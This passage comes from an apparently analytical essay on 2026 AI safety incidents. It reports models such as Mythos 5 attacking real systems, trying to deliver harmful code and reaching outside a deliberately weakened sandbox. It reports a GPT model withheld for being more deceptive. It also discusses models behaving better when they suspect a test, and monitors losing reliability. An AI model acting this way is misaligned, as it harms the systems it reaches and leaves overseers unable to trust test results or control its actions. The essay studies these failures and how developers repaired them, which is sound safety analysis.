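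The researchers also read the models' reasoning to find out why they stopped short of an attack. Opus 5 and several other models mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored zero because an attack was too difficult for it, and a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. This resembles the earlier example of the AI that switched from option A to option B.

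It also supports the reply that developers can anticipate a switch if they look at the right evidence. Counting only completed attacks would have revealed nothing wrong with GPT-5.5, but its reasons for stopping were already a bad sign. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is less certain, because in 89% of runs that model correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently if it had thought they were real.

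### Signs of correction

Newer Claude models do better on every comparison of this kind. The table combines four measurements. The first column counts severely harmful actions in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident. The second comes from the UK institute's 100 exercises. The third gives the share of test scenarios in which the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment meant to confine it. Help Net Security published these figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

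The last column gives the share of transcripts in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures, which come from an AI investigator that examined each model's internal activity during Anthropic's automated audits. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Harmful action in the recreated incident | Tried to deliver harmful code | Went outside the sandbox | Test awareness affected a choice |
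|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 80% | 60% | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | about 30% | 1% | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 30% | 0.3% | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | 0% | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | – | – | 3.1% | 43% |

The size of the improvement depends on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never completed an attack in the institute's exercises but still did serious harm in nearly a third of Anthropic's replays. A developer with only the institute's figures might have thought the problem was nearly gone.

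Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. It suspects that changes to its training explain the improvement, and it found that adding more training tasks about good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training, which is encouraging. But repairs to the Go program KataGo also worked well on many new positions, and exceptions still turned up when someone searched for them. Anthropic has added tests based on these incidents but thinks other gaps probably remain.

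OpenAI caught a problem at an earlier stage. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This case went as supporters of the gradual view hope, since tests detected that the new model had got worse and the company held it back before customers could use it.

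### Why better test results may not mean better behaviour

The figures in the table's last column rise as the misbehaviour in the other columns falls. Models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

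Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of the runs where it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 5% of runs, testers will see it misbehave in 57%. If a later model suspects a test in 95% of runs, testers will see it misbehave in only 3%, even if its behaviour outside tests has not changed.

Nobody knows how much this explains the real figures. In the institute's exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

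Suspicion does not explain every improvement. Opus 4.5 behaved better after Anthropic made it less suspicious, and developers could make similar comparisons for newer models. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes how often the model recognises tests but little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also make models behave worse in tests than they would in real use. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might be more careful with real systems. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found models treating their surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of its own internal use, where the work was real. They recommend that testers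 count misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

The tools for catching such behaviour in everyday use are also getting less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let monitors catch an agent doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

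### How long the repairs took

Some repairs were quick. Anthropic disclosed its first incidents on 30 July and published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. By September it had strengthened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set stricter rules for outside partners. These measures make a break-in less likely whatever the model tries to do.

Changing the models took longer. Mythos 5 came out in June. About four months later, the institute's October report included results for Opus 5.5, the first model in the table with a low rate of leaving the sandbox. This interval is only a rough measure of repair time, because Anthropic may have changed its training before it knew about the incidents, and some of the improvement may come from test awareness.

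Understanding the failure took about as long as replacing the model, so developers were building new models before anyone had a settled account of what had gone wrong with the old one. The institute published its analysis almost three months after the incident, late enough to include three newer Claude models. Anthropic's first explanation lasted less than two months, and the company has still not found a root cause. METR's independent review was due to run for at least eight weeks.

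Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company that stopped work for the four months this repair seems to have taken could lose its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely, but that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

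### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false pause.

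The delay gives Anthropic six more weeks to prepare for one model but barely affects the overall pace. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its forecasting model to estimate how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Two to three days is about 2% of the four months between Mythos 5 and the improved models.

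Anthropic is also trying a different measure. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Such a rule acts repeatedly on the process by which each AI helps build the next, so its effects add up. Lifland gives these median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume that the waits continue throughout a period of rapid progress:

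| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By these estimates, even the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about half the time between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. Lifland would wait even longer. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he mentions international coordination much less.

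### Forecasts of how many repairs there will be time for

Even if AI capabilities improve roughly continuously, each step could take many months or only a few, so the time available to correct mismatches depends on when AI takes over AI research. Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its successors without human help but may be able to soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

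The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

If each repair takes four months and developers make them one after another, they have time for about six repairs in Patel's two years and nearly 40 by Erdil's median date. Someone who expects Erdil's timeline can reasonably worry less about the failures of 2026, even if they agree with Patel about how serious those failures were. The number of repairs matters less if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the lessons will not carry over to the first system whose failure would be fatal.

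Repairs could also take up more of the available time as research accelerates. If AI research ran ten times as fast and a repair still took four months, capabilities would advance by 40 months' worth of today's progress before the repair was ready. Google DeepMind's researchers hope AI will speed up safety research, and if it also made repairs ten times as fast, the figure would stay at four months. But some of the work in 2026 depended on people reading transcripts, questioning staff and checking one another's conclusions. At the faster pace, capabilities would advance by about a year and a half's worth of today's progress during an eight-week review like METR's.
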